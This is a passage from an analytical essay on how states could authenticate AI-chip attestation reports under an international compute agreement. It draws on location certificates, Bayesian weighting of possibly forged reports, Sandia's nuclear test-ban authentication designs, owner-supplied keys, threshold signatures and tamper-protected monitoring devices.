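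Alpay and Alpay combine a fingerprint with a location check in a "topology certificate". A program that any customer can run on a rented GPU measures how long its processing units take to reach different parts of the memory. The certificate contains hashes of the program, the network timings and a summary of the memory measurements, so that others can check the results without a GPU or a manufacturer's key. In the B200 test that placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre, the timings from 169 public stations also ruled out all 11 decoy sites. The network measurement has a public reference number, so anyone can download the timings. An accused state could use such data without trusting a landmark that its accuser runs.

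But the 44 km result comes from a single machine. The same method placed a V100, an older GPU, only within 270 km, because the nearest station was farther away. In another run, with timings from only 30 landmarks, the method ruled out 9 of 11 decoys but couldn't exclude Reykjavik for a machine supposedly in Sofia, about 3,700 km away. Most of the decoys that Alpay and Alpay name for that run were on other continents, which made them an easier test than a data centre just across a border would be.

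The evidence for identity is weaker. The study covered five GPUs. An RTX 5090 kept an almost identical fingerprint during six hours at full load, and the software distinguished it perfectly from an RTX PRO 6000, a different product with 188 processing units instead of 170. Alpay and Alpay did not compare two chips of the same model, which a dispute over 5,000 H100s would require, and they refer to earlier research for that. Tee and Happel's work on 24 H200s provides better evidence on this point.

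A topology certificate also can't show where a machine was before the measurement. If the accused starts measuring only after the accusation, the accuser can say the chips were moved back before the first measurement. Regular measurements from before the dispute would be much more useful, though whoever controls the host can always refuse to run the program.

### What each test reveals

Every one of these tests gives outsiders information about the accused's computing, and some of it may be more sensitive than the accusation.

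| Test | What it could establish | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Depositing hashes and counter values | Which of two conflicting reports existed first | How often each chip signs |
| Opening entries in a log | What the chip signed on the disputed date | Firmware and configuration, and later perhaps workloads |
| Handing over the chip | Its current count and condition | The design of the server, and the site if inspectors collect the chip there |
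| Taking a hardware fingerprint | That the chip is the registered one | A lasting way to recognise the chip |
| Measuring the location | That the machine is near a landmark | Roughly where the data centre is |

Even a bare counter can reveal information. Langley (2017) argued for removing counters from the web standard, partly because two services that compared time-stamped counter values could probably recognise the same user. A rival that saw a chip's counter every day might work out when a large job began, if the chip signed more reports while it was busy. Laurie and colleagues note that public certificate logs can reveal the names of websites that would otherwise be hard to discover.

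Good design can limit how much this evidence reveals. A state can have its chips sign at fixed times, whether or not they are busy. It can add a random number to each report before hashing it, so that nobody can guess the contents and check the guess against the hash. With a Merkle tree, it can reveal one report out of 41,207 and prove that the report was in the log without revealing the others. None of this helps with location, since a measurement that proves where a data centre is would also help an enemy target it.

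An innocent state may have good reasons to refuse a test. The disputed chips may be at a military site, or the state may suspect that the accuser forged the report to gain access. Refusal is still some evidence of guilt, because a guilty state may have the same reasons and also wants to avoid being caught. If, for illustration, 80% of guilty states and 40% of innocent ones would refuse a particular inspection, a refusal would double the odds of guilt, which is far from proof. Refusal would be stronger evidence if the accused also rejected a less intrusive test, such as having a laboratory in a neutral country examine one chip.

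### How much a damning report should count

The following numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often states forge such reports. Suppose that before any report appears, the probability *p* that the accused has broken the agreement is 5%. A damning signed report turns up in a share *g* = 60% of true violations, and forgery produces one in a share *f* of innocent cases. By Bayes' rule, the probability of guilt after such a report is

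*P*(guilty | report) = *pg* / (*pg* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In 10,000 cases like this, 500 states are guilty, and 300 of them face a true report. If *f* is 1%, 95 of the 9,500 innocent states face a forged one. The probability that an accused state is guilty is then 300/395, or about 76%. If *f* is 0.1%, the forged reports drop to 9.5 and the probability rises to about 97%. If a determined rival raises *f* to 5%, the probability falls to 39%.

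The result depends heavily on *f*. The mathematics of signatures is almost no help in estimating *f*, which depends on who could have obtained the keys and who would gain from a false accusation. Presenting more signatures may not change the result much. An accuser who has stolen a manufacturer's database can sign as 5,000 chips almost as easily as one, so the council shouldn't treat 5,000 reports as 5,000 independent pieces of evidence.

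Other evidence can raise or lower the probability of guilt. A refusal that doubles the odds would raise it from 76% to about 86%. Suppose instead that the accused produces a conflicting report with the same number, which it deposited with independent parties months earlier. If this happens in half of all forgeries but in only 1% of true cases, where a guilty state prepared the conflict in advance, 3 of the 300 guilty states and 47.5 of the 95 innocent ones remain. The probability of guilt then falls from 76% to about 6%.

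## Can keys be held so that no single party can forge?

How much weight an incriminating report deserves depends heavily on who could have obtained the keys. An agreement can reduce this uncertainty by accepting only reports signed with several keys, held by parties who distrust one another. Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of US nuclear weapons, worked out how to do this for test-ban treaties in the 1970s and 1980s. Much of its solution would also work for AI chips.

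### A seismic station that two rivals can trust

*A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* (Simmons, 1988) describes the problem as Sandia faced it in the early 1970s. The United States wanted seismic stations to check whether the Soviet Union was obeying a proposed ban on all nuclear tests. The Americans feared that the Soviets would replace the record of an explosion with a record of a quiet day. The Soviets, worried that the stations would send home more than seismic data, insisted on reading every message, which ruled out encryption.

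In 1972 Simmons and two colleagues found a compromise. The station sent its data in readable form and added an authenticator, a short number computed from the whole message with a secret key. The Americans would hand over the key after the transmission, so the Soviets could repeat the calculation and confirm that the number hid nothing. The Soviets would have had to work out the key from a message and its authenticator to fake a message, and the Americans would have had to solve the same problem to hide a secret in the authenticator. If each block of data had a new key, the Soviets would have to wait for each key only about as long as a signal takes to travel to the other side and back by satellite.

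This satisfied the two countries, but it could not convince anybody else. An authenticator is made and checked with the same secret, so either side could forge a message or disown a true one. The Americans, for example, could have made an authenticator for an explosion that never happened.

Public-key signatures, which entered the open literature a few years later, solved part of the problem. The station would sign each message with a secret key that it erased if anyone tampered with it, and the Soviets and other countries would get the public key. Each message would include the station's number, the date, the time and a message number. The Soviets could check every message immediately but couldn't forge one. But the Americans had installed the secret key and could have kept a copy, which would have let them forge messages.

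Simmons points out that the copy would matter only if the United States had to convince others. It needed no one's agreement in 1962, when it resumed atmospheric tests because the Soviet Union had broken a moratorium the year before. But if it took its evidence to the United Nations or NATO, the Soviets could call an incriminating message an American forgery, and the Americans could not prove otherwise. Evidence from AI chips has the same weakness today, except that the suspected forger is whoever made the chip's key or could have copied it.

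Sandia considered a single key made by combining a secret number from each party, so that nobody would know the key. The designers dropped the idea because of doubts about equipment, presumably because somebody would have had to build the device that combined the numbers, and the others would have had to trust it. Instead, they chose to have the host country, the monitoring country and an arbiter each build a separate device. Each gives its device a key that only it knows and shares the public key with everyone. The data passes through all three devices, and a message counts only if it passes all three checks.

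| Design | Who could forge a message | Can it convince an outsider? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared secret (1972) | Either country, once it has the key | No |
| One public-key signature | The country that installed the key | No |
| Three signing devices | Only all three parties together | Yes |

The monitoring country can't frame the host under this design unless it obtains the host's key. The host can't discredit true evidence by leaking its key, because a forger would still lack the other two keys. If the host and the arbiter conspire, the monitoring country can still recognise a false message with its own key, though it may not be able to persuade anyone else. Simmons's companion paper, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, concludes that each party has to trust only the part it supplied.

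That conclusion assumes that the sensors work and that any cheating happens to the data afterwards. Three valid signatures would show that the station sent a reading, but not what shook the ground. A report from an AI chip could likewise carry three valid signatures and still come with a false claim about who was using the chip.

All three signatures could also fail together if somebody broke the mathematics behind them. Simmons notes that the parties can reduce this risk by using different algorithms, and describes codes that stay secure however much computing power a forger has. The smallest example has eight code words. In treaty terms, the monitoring country picks four that it will accept, two meaning "quiet" and two meaning "explosion". The arbiter secretly picks one word from each pair and gives those two to the station. If the monitoring country wants to fake an explosion, it has to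 guess which of the two "explosion" words the arbiter will certify, so it has a 1/2 chance of being caught. Longer codes make a forgery more likely to be caught but require a great deal of secret material. The arbiter knows every word, so the parties have to trust it not to forge.

### From theory to equipment

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 called for a worldwide network of monitoring stations. Sandia's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommended public-key authentication for treaties with many members, and its use at every critical station. Simmons's argument explains why, because if the members had shared a secret, every country able to check a reading could also have forged one. Sandia also built a signing module for treaty equipment, and *Public-key data authentication for treaty verification* recommends it both for treaties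 between two countries and for treaties among many.

Signing at the station does not protect every later step. *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996) identified the network's data centre as a potential single point of failure. NVIDIA's cloud plays a similar role in Fleet Intelligence, but no chip signs the telemetry before it arrives.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes safeguards the test-ban network had besides signatures. These included comparing each station's signals with those from the rest of the network, and locked vaults with switches that report an intrusion. A faked explosion at one station would look suspicious if neighbouring stations had recorded nothing. A training run in one data centre produces no signal at neighbouring ones, so an AI agreement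 would depend more on its signatures.

The Red Box, a later device designed at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in 2014 for use inside nuclear sites, collects readings from a group of sensors. According to *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data Through the use of Secret and Public Cryptographic Keys*, it checks that the readings came from authentic equipment, signs them and passes them to the host, which can remove sensitive parts before the monitoring country sees the rest. The design is meant to let the monitoring country trust what remains. It stops the host from altering readings, and the host could keep a copy of everything the box sent, which would help if the monitoring country later produced a different version. It would not stop someone who had copied the box's signing key from forging readings.

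*CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) presents a Sandia protocol for small sensors such as door switches, motion detectors and cameras. Each sensor signs its data at the source and numbers every message so that deletions can be detected. If the sensor's case detects tampering, it destroys the secret key, so a thief can't get the key by opening the sensor. In the public-key version, the base station that receives the data can't forge it either, because it holds only the public key. But anyone who copied the secret key before the case was closed could still forge data.

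### Who had the device last?

The parties therefore have to watch how a device is built as well as how it is used. Under the framework in Brotz's *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, equipment bought from a shop still counts as the host's if the host was the last party to have sole control of it. This rule is also useful for AI chips. A state that accepts a chip or a monitor from a rival should ask who last had sole control of it, regardless of the name on the label.

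Brotz proposes inspecting a device at each stage of its design. Inspectors compare the circuit diagram with the agreed requirements, then the board layout with the diagram, and so on, looking for missing or extra functions. Many of the tools for these comparisons do not yet exist.

*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) adds random selection. The two countries design the device together, and either can veto it. The host prepares several copies. The monitoring country picks one for use and takes at least one home to dismantle, and the two countries store the rest under joint seal.

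An AI agreement could reverse the roles to protect the accused. Suppose the monitoring country supplies ten devices, and the accused picks one to install and three to take apart. If one device is rigged, there is a 10% chance that the accused installs it. Rigging more of them also makes discovery more likely:

| Rigged devices out of ten | Chance that a rigged one is installed and none is dismantled |
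|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 9.5% |

The monitoring country could not do better than about 13% if dismantling a rigged device reveals the tampering. That is a large assumption for a modern chip, which may hide a change that ordinary inspection would miss. MacArthur and colleagues also leave aside the case of a country that isn't committed to the treaty. An accuser that plants evidence is such a country, so the accused should control the random choice itself.

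### Adding a second key to an AI chip

Currently, the manufacturer's key alone authenticates an AI chip's report. If the operator also had to sign every report with a key the manufacturer had never held, a thief with the manufacturer's whole database still could not frame that operator.

**Owner-supplied entropy.** Caliptra, the open design for a chip's security component, puts a second secret inside the chip. After delivery, the owner has the chip store up to 32 bytes of random data, called field entropy, in fuses that it can write only once. In simplified form, the chip derives its new identity key *k* from both secrets:

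*k* = *F*(factory secret, owner's random data)

The Caliptra 2.0 specification (CHIPS Alliance, July 2025) presents this as a defence against someone who obtained the factory secret before the chip arrived. The defence would therefore defeat an accuser who copied the secret in transit and let the delivery continue.

Registration is the weak point, because the chip uses its factory identity to certify its new key, and a thief with the factory secret can certify a false key the same way. The owner has to set up the chip where nobody can interfere, record the new key, and from then on refuse any other identity that the factory key certifies. Under an agreement, the new key would also need to be recorded in the members' register.

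A guilty state could later add more random data to any unused fuses, giving the chip an unregistered identity, and then dismiss the chip's reports as forgeries. An agreement could prevent this by requiring owners to fill all 32 bytes at registration, with inspectors present.

Field entropy is optional, and earlier owners may have used it up before a second-hand buyer gets the chip. It does not protect against someone who reads the fuses afterwards, such as during a repair. Caliptra has no general service for revoking these identities, so owners have to keep their own lists of the ones they accept.

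Two other parts of the design would help an accused state. The manufacturer and the owner both sign the firmware. If the owner's key is recorded in the chip's fuses, the chip refuses firmware that lacks the owner's signature, so the manufacturer alone could not load a dishonest version. Caliptra's certificates carry both an elliptic-curve (ECDSA) signature and a post-quantum one, so someone who had broken only ECDSA could not fool a verifier that required both. Google and Microsoft have committed to using Caliptra in their cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips. NVIDIA contributed to the specification, but CHIPS Alliance does not list it among the committed adopters.

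Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement is a signed statement of ownership that would help distinguish the accused's processors from those in an accuser's laboratory. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies the format. The owner, a cloud company or a fleet manager signs the statement instead of Intel.

Because the signer doesn't have to be the owner, an accuser could sign a statement that its own processor belongs to the accused, and Intel's format would record that name. Bronk and colleagues let the verifier decide whose signatures to trust, so an agreement should require that such statements be signed with a key the accused has registered. Intel's software makes the statements valid for five years by default, though Bronk and colleagues advise shorter periods, and nobody can revoke one individually.

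An endorsement is weaker than a second signature on each report, because the owner signs only once and a forger with the processor's key can reuse that endorsement. The scheme covers Intel's processors but not GPUs. When the Ritual developer wrote *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* in 2026, the tools had not shipped and AMD had announced nothing similar. The July draft by Bronk and colleagues refers to an Intel generator and verifier, so Intel has made at least some progress since then.

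The system in *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to Simmons's separate devices. It ties a processor's attestation report to a second report from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that the cloud company certifies. A forger with only the processor's key would fail the second check. The researchers tested a prototype on Intel machines in Google's cloud. The system assumes that the cloud company is honest and guards its building. An accused state would accept that assumption more readily if it ran the data centre itself than if an American company did.

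A separate industry effort, also called Proof of Cloud, plans to adopt the method. According to the Ritual developer, only its first level works so far. At that level, human witnesses confirm that a particular provider has particular hardware.

**Threshold signatures.** These revive the combined key that Sandia gave up, without ever assembling it in one place. In the simplest version, three parties hold shares that add up to the signing key:

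*k* = *k*₁ + *k*₂ + *k*₃, so *K* = *k*₁*G* + *k*₂*G* + *k*₃*G*

Each party can publish its own *kᵢG*, and anyone can add the three to get the public key *K*. To sign, each party computes its part on its own equipment, and the parts combine into one ordinary signature. Other versions need only some of the shares, such as any two of three. Companies that store cryptocurrency already use threshold signatures so that no employee can spend the money alone. A chipmaker could use them to protect the key that certifies new chips. No maker of AI chips has announced a chip whose attestation reports need shares from rival states.

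**Keys that change over time.** A chip could replace its signing key every day and erase the old one:

*k*ᵢ₊₁ = *H*(*k*ᵢ)

As with AMD's version secrets, the chain runs only one way, so someone who steals Thursday's key can compute Friday's but not Wednesday's. This stops an accuser from stealing a key in March and using it to sign a report dated January, but it doesn't prevent forgeries dated after the theft. Some messaging apps also keep mixing new secrets into their keys, so a thief who copies a key once soon can't compute the current one. An NVIDIA GPU's attestation key already changes with its firmware, but a thief who has the fused secret can compute each new key.

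The chip's key would matter much less if the main record came from other equipment. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes devices that tap the network cables of AI servers and sign hashes of the traffic, while the owner keeps the traffic. Inspectors can later demand a random sample, check it against the hashes and re-run it in a closed facility to see what the servers were doing.

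Neither side has to trust a chip the other made. Several processors from different supply chains compute the same hashes and compare them, and the owner receives a copy of everything the devices send out. Cankaya worries mainly about an inspecting state that steals secrets, but the arrangement would also hinder one that invents evidence, because the accused state's own processor would have a different hash for the same moment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a similar gateway that would hash and timestamp all traffic in and out of a data centre, but both are still only designs.

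| Measure | Forger it stops | Forger who could still succeed | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner-supplied entropy | One who copied the factory secret before delivery | One who reads the chip's fuses later | Published specification, with Google, Microsoft and AMD committed |
| Ownership statement | One who uses a processor the accused never owned | One who steals an endorsed processor's key | Draft format for Intel processors |
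| Operator's signature on each report | One who has only the manufacturer's keys | One who also has the operator's key | Research prototype on Intel processors |
| Threshold signature | Any group with too few shares | A group with enough shares | Used for cryptocurrency, not announced for AI chips |
| Changing keys | One who backdates a report to before the theft | One who dates it after the theft | Used in messaging, not announced for AI chips |
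| Separate monitoring devices | One who has the chip's or manufacturer's keys | One who corrupts every party's device | Designs on paper |

### How much a second key is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that an accuser has a 0.1 chance of obtaining any one key. If an agreement requires two keys and the thefts are independent, the chance of obtaining both is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

One event may give away both keys, however. They might sit in the same chip, use the same broken signature scheme, or belong to two companies that answer to the same government. If the chance *c* of such a common failure is 0.05, and *p* is the chance of obtaining each key separately, the total is

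*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*² = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.06

The second key then makes forgery a little less than half as likely, instead of one-tenth as likely. A third key would hardly help, because *P* would fall only to about 0.051. Keeping two keys but reducing the probability of a common failure from 0.05 to 0.01 would lower *P* to about 0.02. The parties should therefore spend their money on separating the keys before they add more. Caliptra's two secrets are independent until delivery, but they end up in one chip, which then exposes both to the same thief. An operator's key in a separate device would be safer.

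Even when two keys are kept in different buildings, the risks to them may not be fully independent, because an accuser able to compromise one is probably better than average at compromising the other. Suppose half of all accusers have a 0.2 chance of compromising each key and the other half have no chance. The average chance for one key is 0.1, so treating the keys as independent gives a 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 chance of losing both. In this example, the chance is twice that, 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02, not counting failures that expose both keys at once.

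### If the accused refuses to sign

If a report counts only when the accused state has also signed it, a guilty state can suppress true evidence by withholding its signature.

For a fixed number of parties, a threshold scheme makes forgery harder only by making obstruction easier. If *n* parties hold shares of the signing key and any *t* of them can sign, a forger needs *t* shares, and *n* − *t* + 1 parties can block a true report by refusing to sign. These two numbers always add up to *n* + 1. If the accused state is one of three parties and the threshold is two, it can't block a report alone, but the other two can frame it. Raising the threshold to three prevents them from framing it without its share, but also lets it block every report.

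Automatic signing is a better answer. In Simmons's station, the host's device signs everything that passes through it, so no official decides whether to approve a message about an explosion. The host can stop the signing only by silencing the station, which leaves an obvious gap in the numbered messages. Cankaya relies on the same effect, since inspectors would notice if the expected hashes stopped arriving.

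The agreement can then penalize a state for withholding signatures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to switch off AI hardware whose use nobody can adequately verify, with inspectors or other approved methods confirming that it stays off. A state that withheld signatures to protect a secret training run would lose the use of the chips it needed for the run.

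A device's silence still shouldn't count as proof of the original accusation, because the device can break or an accuser could cut its cable. Cankaya notes that a mismatched hash might come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. He recommends testing the system for typical false alarms and agreeing on a procedure for investigating them. A spare device would prevent many of these disputes. If both devices fail, human inspectors could stand in until somebody repairs them, as they could for chips with revoked certificates.

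No rule can ensure that reports from a hidden data centre carry both signatures. The council should therefore require both only for registered chips, and accept reports from unregistered chips but give them much less weight, as with reports missing from the public log. The second key protects a state from forgeries about chips it admits to owning, but it would give an accuser more reason to invent a secret site instead.

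### Cost, delay and chips already sold

Joint custody is slow because two rival states have to agree on a design, inspect it at every stage, build spare copies and guard them all. MacArthur and colleagues concede that random selection can become "cumbersome and expensive" if carried to extremes, and that nobody understands its practical side well.

The parties can limit the expense by applying joint custody to a few devices at each site instead of to every chip. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a system that costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 5,000 H100s at $30,000 each, those limits would be $15 million and $1.5 million. No one has yet built the system at either price. Cankaya's design uses existing components so that the parties can install the equipment within weeks or months.

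The objection about chips already sold is correct for the chips themselves. An H100's identity comes from fuses that nobody can change, so its owner can't add a second secret to it, but equipment around the chip can still add a second signature. The test-ban network faced a similar problem with its older stations, and Herrington's *Data surety demonstrations* reports that Sandia demonstrated hardware authentication in both a retrofit and a new system. For old GPUs, an agreement could accept a chip's report only with a matching record from the monitoring devices at its site.

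Such devices also need physical protection. Cankaya does not expect seals and tamper-resistant cases to stop a capable state in the near future, and assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will monitor the equipment. The guards could come from several countries and watch one another. A forger would then have to deceive or bribe guards as well as steal keys, and investigators could question the guards about a disputed incident.
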